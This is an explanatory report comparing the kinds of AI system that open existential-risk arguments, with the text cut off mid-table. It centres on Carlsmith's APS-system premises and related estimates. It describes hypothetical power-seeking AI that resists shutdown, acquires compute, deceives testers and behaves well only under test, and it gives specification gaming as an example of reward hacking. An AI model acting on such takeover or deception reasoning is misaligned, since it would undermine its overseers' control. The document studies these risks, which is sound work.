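# Which kind of AI system opens an AI risk argument: APS systems, AGI, transformative AI or superintelligence

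## What does it mean for an AI risk argument to open with a kind of system?

The claim that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's prospects, usually rests on an argument with several steps. People who make or examine the claim often write these steps as numbered premises so that readers can see which one to doubt. The first premise is typically that engineers will build, often by a certain date, a kind of AI that did not exist when the author wrote. The later premises concern what happens after that.

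In this report, a chain is an argument of this form, and its opening system is the kind of AI in its first premise. Authors disagree about which kind to start from. Some choose AI that matches people at most mental work, some AI that transforms the economy, some AI far more intelligent than any human, and some AI that makes plans and can work out what it would gain from power. These could arrive years apart, and some might never arrive. So "the chance of catastrophe given AI" has no definite value until someone specifies which kind "AI" means.

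### A chain in two lines

The shortest such argument has two premises: a system of kind S will arrive by some date, and if it arrives, catastrophe follows. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use almost exactly this form in *AI Survival Stories*. Their premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They consider the next few thousand years, and by "extremely powerful" they mean capable enough to threaten humanity's survival.

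This definition affects which premise a critic has to reject. Suppose a critic thinks that no AI could ever threaten humanity, however clever it is. The critic has to reject the first premise of Cappelen and colleagues' argument because, if the critic is right, no AI will ever meet their definition of extremely powerful. If Cappelen and colleagues had defined S as AI that outperforms people at every task, the same critic could have accepted the first premise and rejected the second.

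Most authors split the second premise into several steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) has four: some AI systems become capable enough to pose an existential risk, some of those develop goals that conflict with human goals, some of those seek power, and their power-seeking disempowers humanity, which amounts to an existential catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six premises and sets a deadline of 2070. A few steps recur however many an author uses. The timeline step is the claim that the opening system will be possible, or will exist, by the stated date. The alignment step is the claim that engineers will find it hard to build such systems without harmful unintended aims. The disempowerment step is the claim that systems with such aims would permanently take control from nearly all humans.

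The word "if" in the second premise signals a conditional probability, which is the chance of one thing on the supposition that another has happened. An invented case shows how it works. A forecaster divides the possible courses of the next fifty years into 100, all equally likely in her view. In 80 of them engineers build human-level AI, and in 8 of those 80 that AI brings about a catastrophe. Her probability for the first step is therefore 80%. For the second step the 20 futures without human-level AI drop out of the count, so her probability is 8 in 80, or 10%. Multiplying the two gives back the 8 futures in 100 that she started with:

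$$P(S \text{ and catastrophe}) = P(S) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid S) = 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$$

The upright bar means "given". In a longer chain, each step's probability likewise assumes that all the earlier steps hold, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole story. That figure covers only catastrophes that involve S. If a weaker AI causes disaster in some of the other 20 futures, the chain doesn't count those disasters.

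People easily forget that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of survival by asking how likely each safeguard is to hold if the previous ones have failed. They illustrate this with a castaway whom either of two shipping companies might rescue. For the second company, the relevant probability is that it sends a boat if the first does not. If the same storm would keep both boats in harbour, that probability is lower than the second company's ordinary record suggests. Likewise, a world in which engineers have built S by 2070 is not an average world. More money has probably gone into AI, and anyone judging the alignment step has to picture that world rather than today's.

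### Misalignment, power-seeking and existential catastrophe

Most of the ways machines fail to do what their designers intended have little to do with these arguments. Carlsmith uses "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't count, because the problem is its skill. A misaligned system may be very skilful at pursuing the wrong objective.

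Hadshar describes two ways this can happen. In specification gaming, the system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal differs from the one they intended. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to collect the most points by driving in a circle, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it afterwards. A robot trained only in rooms with the door on the left may have learned to go left rather than to go to the door.

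The circling boat was misaligned but harmless, so a chain of argument that ends in catastrophe also needs power-seeking. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever is useful to agents of many kinds, with many different goals, in the environments where they act. Examples include money, computing capacity and not being switched off. Because these things help with almost any goal, a system that plans well could have a reason to seek them whatever its own goal is. Carlsmith contrasts this with ordinary accidents. Contamination from a reactor meltdown is hard to clean up, but it does not try to defeat the people cleaning it up, whereas a power-seeking system would actively resist them. He also thinks people can more easily limit the harm from a system that does not seek power, since it will not try to gain more power or fight to keep what it has when they intervene.

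The chain ends in existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith and Hadshar both define, following the philosopher Toby Ord, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction fits this definition, and so might a future in which people survive with no say over anything that matters. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes: extinction, near-extinction (a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years), loss of autonomy (AI systems so dominant that humans can no longer make meaningful choices) and loss of control (AI systems rule politically but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives). They count the first three as failures to survive, but not the fourth. Yet political rule by AI systems, if it were permanent, could plausibly satisfy Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment, and he would then need his separate last premise to call it a catastrophe.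 So two authors can agree on the opening system and still report different odds because their chains end in different places. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability.

### Four kinds of opening system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, although authors set different thresholds for it. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a stricter standard, met when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

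Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky gave the term this meaning in 2016, defining it by the size of the change rather than by a list of abilities.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, calls this by far the highest bar among the usual terms, but adds that AI might meet it soon after meeting the others.

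Carlsmith coined the term "APS system" for AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it understands the world well enough when planning to predict what gaining power over people would lead to.

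One way to sort these kinds of system is by what an observer would have to check to tell whether one had arrived. For AGI, HLMI and superintelligence, the observer compares the machine's performance with that of people. For transformative AI, the observer looks for a change in society, since only that meets the definition, and a laboratory test could at best support a prediction of one. For APS systems, the observer has to check performance and also learn something about how the machine arrives at its actions, including whether it pursues objectives by means of plans and whether those plans draw on a realistic model of human power. Carlsmith does not assume that this will be easy to tell.

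The sorting matters for the alignment step because that step concerns a system's aims, and comparing performance doesn't show whether a system has any. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a system could excel across many cognitive domains, and so count as AGI on an economic definition, while lacking the autonomous pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers. An argument that opens with AGI therefore has to introduce goals at a later step, whereas one that opens with APS systems includes them from the start. Hadshar's first step also includes goals, as Carlsmith's does. Along with claims about dates and capability, it claims that some systems will pursue goals consistently over long periods and will be aware that they are AI systems.

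### One future, two answers

In 80 of the forecaster's 100 futures, people build human-level AI. Suppose that engineers go on to build superintelligence in 40 of those 80, and that all 8 catastrophes happen in those 40. A colleague accepts all these numbers. A journalist asks them both for the probability of catastrophe "given AI". The forecaster takes "AI" to mean human-level AI and answers 8 in 80, or 10%, while her colleague takes it to mean superintelligence and answers 8 in 40, or 20%.

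He looks twice as worried as she does in print, but both put the chance of catastrophe at 8%. They don't disagree about alignment, so no discovery about alignment would settle their apparent dispute.

Dates cause the same kind of confusion. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments that forecasters treat as one: when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to affect society measurably. They observe that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. But they do not think definitions explain every disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk even when they use the same definition.

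### Unsettled usage

None of these terms has a fixed meaning across the literature. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a 2023 review by the Institute for Law & AI, collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It includes about twenty definitions of AGI in terms of task performance alone, and three more in terms of economic competitiveness or impact. Some require competence at a wide range of tasks, others at every task a human can perform. The review concludes that writers use "AGI", "strong AI" and "human-level AI" inconsistently and interchangeably.

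The review also sorts its terms differently from the scheme above, into four groups: the form of the AI, how engineers might reach it, its impact on society, and particular critical capabilities. AGI and superintelligence appear under both form and impact, while HLMI and APS systems are listed under critical capabilities. Most authors define transformative AI by its effects, but one entry in the review defines it purely by ability, as AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.

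Definitions of HLMI differ widely. Besides the definition that requires a system to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the review quotes one that requires it only to perform like an average adult on the key cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. An AI could meet the second definition long before the first. Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that language models drafted most of their prose, use different definitions within a single report. Their summary defines HLMI as machines that outperform humans at every task, while their chapter on definitions describes systems that carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

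Some recent papers trace the problem to the concepts themselves. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because humans differ enormously and nobody has agreed on which tasks to test, how to combine the scores, or what resources to allow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) discusses a research team's 2023 claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Researchers largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, which further testing could not have settled. The preferred label also changes over time. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, increasingly describes the goal as superintelligence rather than AGI.

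The Institute for Law & AI's review does not conclude that the words are useless. Governments have energy and environmental policies even though people dispute the boundaries of "energy" and "the environment". But a chain of probabilities assigns a probability to its first step and conditions every later one on it, so if the opening system is vague, all of the probabilities are too.

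## What is an APS system, and why did Carlsmith start there?

Carlsmith defined his own starting category of AI system instead of using an established term. He was examining the fear that AI systems with the wrong objectives will try to gain power over people and succeed. His first premise includes three of the properties without which that fear makes little sense. He included advanced capability because a weak system would pose little threat even if it tried to gain power. He included agentic planning and strategic awareness because a system that doesn't plan, or can't represent what power would get it, won't seek power as a means to its other aims.

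### The three properties

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some of the tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Besides research and persuasion, Carlsmith lists engineering, hacking, and business, military or political strategy. Because a system has to excel at only some of these tasks, one that hacks better than any human may qualify even if it is bad at political strategy. A system may consist of many smaller ones working together, but it should be able to do the tasks with almost no human help. Carlsmith concedes that this standard is imprecise, partly because the skills that bring power change as technology and society change.

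A system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. She has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and she picks actions whose outcomes score well by her own criteria. For Carlsmith, a machine can run any algorithm, as long as what it does is close enough to this that an observer can predict its behaviour in the same way.

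This is a modest notion of agency. A system can qualify without having an explicit formula for its goals, holding the same goals in every situation, or caring about the distant future. It can qualify even if it plans only when someone gives it a task, or only answers questions.

Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness is whether a planner's models of the world would let it answer certain questions about power roughly as well as a human could. Examples include what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use the same models when it makes its plans.

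### Which systems qualify

Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill are not agentic planners. Forest fires bring about one type of outcome fairly reliably, so they meet many looser definitions of agency. Carlsmith excludes them because they don't use a model of the world to pursue the outcomes they cause.

Carlsmith thinks the game-playing program AlphaGo plans, as does MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to choose its moves. But AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness. Its models cover only the Go board, so it can't represent someone switching it off or plan to prevent it. Carlsmith thinks the same is true of self-driving cars, though he says he hasn't investigated them. As he understands it, they combine long-range route planning on a sparse map with short-term predictions of behaviour on the road, and neither would help them answer a question about power.

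Other cases are unclear. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but Carlsmith leaves open whether it does anything close to representing the long-term consequences of its actions. A language model like GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict human text, might in principle plan as it generates its output, but the output wouldn't necessarily reveal this.

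To count as an agentic planner, a system must select its output because that output promotes some objective it has. Writing out a plan isn't enough. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request has produced a description of actions, much as it might produce a translation.

Components can pass the test together even if none of them passes it alone. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that the first rates highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The assembled system pursues higher earnings, though no single component does, and it does so using a broad picture of the world. It therefore has both agentic planning and strategic awareness.

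### From planning to power-seeking

The two agency properties support a later step in Carlsmith's argument. He argues that if a system is planning in pursuit of a bad objective and can recognise that power would help, we should expect it to seek power by default. He says he tried to build something like the validity of this prediction into his definitions.

He also says this is one of the places where his argument is most likely to mislead, because someone might use a weak notion of planning when claiming that such systems will exist and a stronger one when claiming that they will seek power. A later section covers broader doubts about whether AI systems will be agents at all.

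Even if the inference is sound, the definition of an APS system doesn't include power-seeking. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electrical grid and is meant to supply two towns, but its objective is flawed and it plans cleverly to supply only one. It might never consider plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because its training discouraged it from searching for them. Carlsmith thinks such a system is possible but a "delicate dance" to create, because it would have to keep overlooking something useful that it is well able to recognise. He thinks it would be great news for safety if developers could easily produce systems like this.

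### Why Carlsmith rejected the usual terms

Carlsmith's main objection to starting the argument with human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence is that the threat doesn't require systems that capable. A group of systems might disempower humanity with superhuman skill in a few areas that bring power, even if people still outperformed them at plenty of other work. Starting with one of the stronger concepts would leave out that possibility.

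He also finds the terms unclear. "Human-level AI" can mean a system that is generically as intelligent as a human, a system that can do anything a given human can do, or a level of automation close to HLMI. He prefers the last and would choose it if he needed a more precise threshold. "AGI" is sometimes a synonym for human-level AI and sometimes a name for a human-like ability to learn, and he complains that the usual contrast with "narrow AI" confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. Some people use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that surpasses the whole of human civilisation, but he isn't sure how to understand that, and civilisation's own abilities keep changing.

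Carlsmith has a different objection to starting with transformative AI. If AI systems disempowered all humans, that would be a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, so the AI involved would be transformative by definition. But he is trying to forecast that disempowerment, so he wants an opening premise about its cause, and the transformation is "the result, not the cause". Some writers use a more mechanical standard, such as a given rate of economic growth. He replies that AI systems could disempower people without growth reaching that rate.

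To estimate a date, however, he had to rely on forecasts for the concepts he had set aside. He cites Ajeya Cotra's model, which put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at more than 65%, and a forecast on the public platform Metaculus with a median of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI. He also cites a 2017 survey of experts, whose median probability for HLMI by 2066 was either above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the question was worded. None of these forecasts is for APS systems. His own figure of 65% by 2070 is a judgement informed by them, and he invites readers to substitute another number or even another milestone.

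### A threshold that errs on the low side

Carlsmith acknowledges that his low bar includes some systems that might not be very threatening, individually or together, because he leans towards conditions that are "necessary" for risk rather than "sufficient" for it. He asks readers to bear this in mind when they assign probabilities. Stronger thresholds have less of this problem, but he hasn't heard of any capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists.

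A system could qualify as APS and still pose little danger. Carlsmith gives the example of a superb hacker who tries to gain power through journalism, even though she is a poor writer. An APS system could likewise be superhuman in one field but seek power through another in which it is mediocre.

Carlsmith says in a footnote that systems which don't qualify as APS might also seek power in unintended ways. For this and similar reasons, he treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

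### The six premises

The table gives Carlsmith's conditional credences from 2021 and their running product.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
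| Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways, with high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage in total) | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise depends on a distinction between two standards of safety. The higher standard requires that a system not seek power in unintended ways in any physically possible circumstances, while the lower one requires this only in the circumstances the system actually encounters. He expects the higher standard to be very difficult to meet, but the premise concerns the lower one. He is much less sure how difficult that will be, because developers can limit a system's abilities, watch it, and train hard against any power-seeking they observe. The premise also compares building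 safe systems with building unsafe ones that look good enough for someone to deploy. This adds more doubt, because he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system successfully deceives its testers.

Carlsmith thinks serious failures are fairly likely if the first three premises hold, since developers are then probably building systems that are tempting to deploy but unsafe. He gives the fourth premise only 65% because smaller incidents may have alerted people by then, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He says he hasn't thought much about the sixth premise, but he thinks the unintended, permanent disempowerment of humanity would very likely be catastrophic.

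Carlsmith's overall estimate is about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit every premise. Dividing the 5% by his 65% probability that APS systems become feasible by 2070 implies a probability of catastrophe of roughly 8% if they do.

He put little weight on the exact figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note putting the total above 10%. He didn't update his credences for the separate premises, so readers can't tell from the note whether he had come to expect APS systems sooner or to think them more dangerous. A later section examines the credences that the report's reviewers and professional forecasters gave for the same premises.

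### Why there is a premise about incentives

Carlsmith defines an APS system by its planning and strategic awareness as well as its capability, so he has to argue separately, in a second premise, that people will want to build agents. He would hardly have needed that premise if he had defined the system by capability alone, because he takes it for granted that people will have strong incentives to automate tasks such as research and strategy. But developers might be able to automate those tasks with systems that don't plan and aren't strategically aware.

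Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If people want tables, and the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay the same for fireproof ones. Similarly, developers could have incentives to build APS systems without caring about planning or strategic awareness for their own sake.

His strongest reason for expecting such incentives is that agency is useful. Selling a new product or running a series of experiments involves choosing actions by their likely results, often in unfamiliar conditions with little room for trial and error. A system that can't do this will be of limited help. Training methods may also lead to APS systems. The most efficient way to automate many tasks might be to train a general planner with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt it to each job. It is also hard to keep a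 system ignorant of its own situation when it has learned from huge quantities of internet text. Planning might even develop in a system that developers optimise for something else, such as predicting text, and they might not notice.

However, tasks such as translation and classifying proteins don't seem to need agency. Specialised systems may need less of it, and fear of the risk could lead developers to choose safer designs. Carlsmith is also wary of arguing that machines will need an ability for a task because humans use it, since he thinks such claims have a poor record. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 had little big-picture understanding of what was going on, though people might have expected automated driving to require it.

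Carlsmith gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mostly because collections of specialised systems, or neural networks that don't plan in the relevant sense, might do nearly all the valuable work. He would be substantially comforted if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

An appendix to Carlsmith's report contains a shorter argument without this premise. He assigns 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to their being hard to make safe, and 20% to the unsafe ones disempowering humans on a catastrophic scale, which again comes to about 5%. Incentives still matter in this version, but the reader has to consider them in the second step, which concerns unsafe systems that look attractive to deploy.

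### What the low bar leaves for the disempowerment premise

The fourth premise already assumes a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith puts at about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. But a disaster can be even more expensive without humans losing control of civilisation. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19, which did not lead to such a loss, cost the United States about $16 trillion. The fifth premise therefore has to cover everything between a trillion-dollar disaster and the permanent loss of human power.

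Carlsmith's definition of an APS system doesn't require it to outperform humans in every strategically important field, which he notes is an important difference from Bostrom's superintelligence. Even a system that far outperforms the best individual workers may not outperform the best human organisations equipped with the best technology, which by then could include AI systems that do what people want. So it matters a great deal whether a power-seeking system can improve its abilities or acquire new ones, and the first premise doesn't guarantee that it can.

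Carlsmith describes several obstacles to an AI system gaining power. To get more computing power, a system has to buy, steal or manufacture it, and a semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. To gain power by hacking, it has to overcome the defences of its own time rather than those of 2021. Laboratories and factories are hard to hide. Automated factories and weapons would be easier for it to control than ones that need human workers, so its chances also depend on how much of the economy people have already automated.

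Some writers deal with these obstacles by assuming a sudden takeoff, in which AI improves too quickly for anything to restrain it. Carlsmith doesn't assume this, or that a single system comes to dominate the others. The weaker systems he has in mind could still succeed by acting in large numbers, whether or not they cooperated, and his fifth premise counts their combined effect. But he thinks going from seeking power to keeping it is a substantial step, and he gives it a probability of only 40% even if the first four premises are true.

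### Hadshar's four preconditions

Carlsmith's first premise combines a date, a level of skill and two features of agency, so the reader has to judge them all with a single probability. In 2023 Hadshar separated them. Her argument starts with "preconditions", which she divides into timelines, capabilities, goal-directedness and situational awareness. She has no separate premise about incentives because she states directly that some systems with these features will exist.

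Her conditions differ from Carlsmith's in substance as well as layout. Her capability condition requires systems that perform many important tasks at or above human level, while his requires a system to outperform the best humans, but only at some tasks that bring power. A system that only matched a competent professional in most fields could meet her capability condition but not his.

Hadshar's condition on agency is stricter than Carlsmith's. Her systems pursue goals consistently over long periods, whereas his may plan for a single short task. Her fourth condition is situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. Carlsmith's strategic awareness is an understanding of what power would bring. Situational awareness would especially concern someone worried that a system might behave well only during its tests.

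Her summary of the preconditions refers to systems "sufficiently capable to pose an existential risk". Read literally, this sets a threshold sufficient for existential risk, which Carlsmith said he was not offering. It leaves less for the later steps to establish and, like Cappelen and colleagues' definition, means that some objections apply to the first step of the argument instead of later ones.

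Separating the conditions makes it easier to see where the evidence is weak. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI. One of them thought the evidence for goal-directedness was weaker than the evidence for other parts of the argument, and that this made the evidence for power-seeking weaker too.

### Carlsmith's later essays

Carlsmith still argues from APS systems in *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, a condensed form of the report that he prepared for an Oxford University Press collection. In his 2024 and 2025 essays, though, he split the concept up and turned to superintelligent agents.

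Carlsmith began splitting these properties into finer conditions in his 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, where planning and strategic awareness return as "agential prerequisites" for an AI to attempt a takeover. The AI must be able to plan, and its behaviour must actually come from planning, which might not be true of a language model that can plan. It must also stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers must include taking over. He adds two conditions on its motives. It must care about outcomes in the world, and it must do so over a long enough period. An assistant with five minutes to fetch a coffee gains nothing from a takeover that would take a month. Carlsmith had deliberately left long-term goals out of his 2021 definition.

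He made these changes because he had become dissatisfied with the step from planning to power-seeking. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, from February 2025, he writes that some of his earlier work left the idea behind that step too vague. Besides showing that power would be of some use to a system, one has to weigh its best plan for seizing power against its best alternative, accounting for the chance of failure and anything it would be unwilling to do along the way. He compares the choice to an employee's decision about whether to hack her company's payment system. In these essays, "incentives" refers to an AI's reasons for seizing power, whereas in the 2021 report it referred to people's reasons for building APS systems.

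Carlsmith's later writing also concerns more capable systems. His August 2024 notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, describe the systems that people fear as strategically aware planners with long time horizons and a very broad range of vastly superhuman abilities. This description shares planning and strategic awareness with the APS definition but sets a far higher level of ability. The February 2025 reworking, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, explicitly addresses the problem for "full-blown superintelligences", which he defines as AI far better than any human expert at basically any cognitive task where such superiority is possible.

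Carlsmith gives several reasons for moving his focus from APS systems to superintelligent agents. In the introduction to his 2025 series, *How do we solve the alignment problem*, he writes that some people are trying hard to build such agents and that he expects they will succeed, perhaps very soon. He thinks it is useful to prepare now for the special difficulties these agents would bring, and to work on an especially hard version of the alignment problem to understand it better. He adds that less capable systems will probably still be strongly superhuman in a few important fields, and so will raise some of the same difficulties early.

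His purpose had also changed. In 2021 he was estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and starting with a system more powerful than the threat required would have made him miss some of the ways it could happen. In the 2025 series he asks how to prevent one and doesn't assign probabilities to a list of premises. He considers focusing on an earlier milestone, getting safe help from AIs that are closer to human level or have more uneven abilities, but decides against it. These AIs could easily meet his 2021 capability condition, and he now calls them "a key source of hope" because people might use them to make the arrival of superintelligence safer.

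## What do arguments assume when they open with AGI, human-level AI or transformative AI?

Carlsmith's argument has six premises. In September 2022, Nick Beckstead expressed a similar worry in two. He worked at the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was offering prizes for work that changed its views on AI. He published his own odds so that entrants knew what they had to shift. He put the chance that people would develop AGI at 20% by January 2043 and 60% by January 2100. If they developed it by 2070, he thought there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and, as a result, go extinct or drastically curtail its own future potential.

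We can't multiply these numbers directly, because Beckstead gave no timeline figure for 2070. He did describe his probabilities as a rough trapezoid running to 2100, about twice as high at the start as at the end. If the slope is straight, that implies a chance of about 41% by 2070. Multiplying that by his 15% conditional figure gives about 6%. Carlsmith's 2021 total was about 5%, from a 65% chance of APS systems and an 8% chance of catastrophe given them. The totals are close even though Beckstead's timeline figure is much lower and his conditional figure is nearly twice as high. The comparison is only approximate, because Beckstead set no deadline for the catastrophe, while all of Carlsmith's premises share the 2070 deadline.

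### What the two funders meant by AGI

Beckstead asked entrants to imagine a world in which, for any person who can do any job, some computer program, not necessarily the same one each time, can do the same job for $25 an hour or less. Whole companies would consist of AI managers and AI workers. He would count AGI as developed once AI systems powered a transformation as profound as the one in that imagined world, even if a few jobs, such as giving emotional support, still needed humans.

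Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest the next year with the same two-step form. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for the probability of AGI by January 2043, and for the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if people develop AGI by 2070. By AGI they meant something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Their real interest was the existential threat, so they also welcomed essays about transformative AI, human-level AI or PASTA, Karnofsky's name for AI that automates scientific and technological progress.

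The two definitions look alike, but they put deployment in different steps of the argument. Beckstead's AGI has to power a transformation, which requires widespread deployment, so his first step already includes it. Schukraft and Favaloro's AGI only has to be trainable for the work at an affordable price. It would meet their definition even if a government banned it the day after its invention, so the chance of such a ban belongs in the second step.

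### One number for five premises

Beckstead said he relied a good deal on Carlsmith's analysis for his 15% estimate, though he thought Carlsmith's final estimate was perhaps somewhat low. Beckstead's 15% has to cover all of Carlsmith's second to sixth premises, from the incentives to build planning agents to the claim that losing power to them would be a catastrophe.

The definition of AGI makes some of those premises easier to accept. Carlsmith had to argue that people would want planning agents, since a lot of valuable work might not need them. But if AI can do every job, it can run a company, and it is hard to see how it could do that without the system making plans. No single program has to be the planner. In Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive, separate programs that aren't planners form one together. So the incentives premise is nearly certain once AGI in Beckstead's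 sense exists, although it doesn't follow from the definition.

The disempowerment step also gets easier in a world of AI-run companies, because they remove much of the need for human workers, which Carlsmith counted among the obstacles to an AI takeover. Some of the gap between Beckstead's 15% and Carlsmith's 8% could come from this, and some must come from Beckstead's greater pessimism, but the published figures aren't enough to separate the two.

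The main drawback of a single conditional probability is that it hides the estimates behind it. Two forecasters could both say 15% for different reasons. One thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have dangerous aims and a 30% chance that dangerous AGI would take over. The other puts those chances at 30% and 50%. If researchers then proved that alignment was impossible, the first forecaster should move to 30% and the second to 50%, but nobody could have predicted this from their answers to the contest question.

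### HLMI as an entry point

An argument can open with human-level ability and still treat the later steps separately. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) tries to map the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic AI risk, and to connect them in software that can take probability estimates. The map is a network rather than a single chain. It starts with analogies and general beliefs about AI, then covers the possible technical paths to high-level machine intelligence, how its abilities might grow afterwards, the aims a system might acquire in training, the effects of safety research, and finally the ways things could go wrong.

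HLMI is a level of performance, and the project explicitly includes high-level intelligence that is distributed and non-agentic. Most of the properties in Carlsmith's definition of an APS system therefore have to be added later in the model.

| What the definition of HLMI leaves out | Where the model supplies it |
|---|---|
| An objective of its own | Learned optimisation: whether training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective |
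| Aims that people can't correct | Misaligned HLMI: whether people can neither align the system in advance nor fix it as they go |
| A reason to gain power | Influence-seeking: whether the system is agent-like, and whether power helps with most aims |
| Ability far beyond the human level | Takeoff: how fast, and how smoothly, progress continues after HLMI |
| The means to win | Decisive strategic advantage: whether one project or coalition could neutralise all opposition |

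These parts affect one another. If people can correct an HLMI, they can deal with bad behaviour as it appears. Otherwise, the danger depends on whether the system hides its aims and how quickly AI is improving, because fast progress leaves less time to notice a problem. Takeoff therefore affects both the alignment and disempowerment steps.

For decisive strategic advantage, the modellers consider a lead project that simply outgrows everyone else until it produces over half of world output. They treat this as an upper bound on the advantage needed, since people have often taken over countries and companies by manipulation, with far fewer resources of their own. They leave a very wide range of uncertainty here.

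The network ends at points of no return rather than at catastrophe itself. In one outcome, a misaligned HLMI, or a coalition that includes one, gains a decisive advantage. Three others involve no such winner. In a "slow-rolling catastrophe", many systems pursue imperfect stand-ins for what people want until civilisation is irreversibly off course. In a "correlated automation failure", many misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from humans. In "extreme Moloch", the AI systems do what their owners want, but competition between the owners destroys most of what people value.

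Only some of these outcomes require power-seeking. A slow-rolling catastrophe requires misaligned systems, but they don't have to seek influence, and extreme Moloch doesn't require misalignment. An argument that opens with APS systems and depends on unintended power-seeking would leave both out of its total. HLMI is a broad enough starting point to cover all four outcomes.

The drawback is that agency becomes an open question in the middle of the model. The modellers treated it as disputed, and the module on whether HLMI would be a goal-maximising agent was still unfinished when they described the failure modes. They also acknowledged that their logic was more black-and-white than they thought justified. For example, they left out worlds with both aligned and misaligned HLMI, and the chance that people recover from a temporary loss of control.

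### A demanding definition and a very small number

An entry to Open Philanthropy's contest shows how much a definition can affect the timeline step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance of AGI by the contest's date at 0.4%, while the judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and both authors thought that AGI was likely to come eventually and might threaten humanity's existence.

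They interpreted the definition strictly, requiring AI to be already doing nearly all human work by 2043, at scale, for no more than $25 an hour. That price has to cover running the system, a share of its training cost, and a robot body where the job needs one. They called this "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from lesser achievements. Among the impressive systems they said would not qualify was a conversational agent as intelligent as a human, which advises heads of government and writes well-cited scientific papers but needs a disproportionate amount of computing power.

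They then multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the ones before.

| Condition to be met by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
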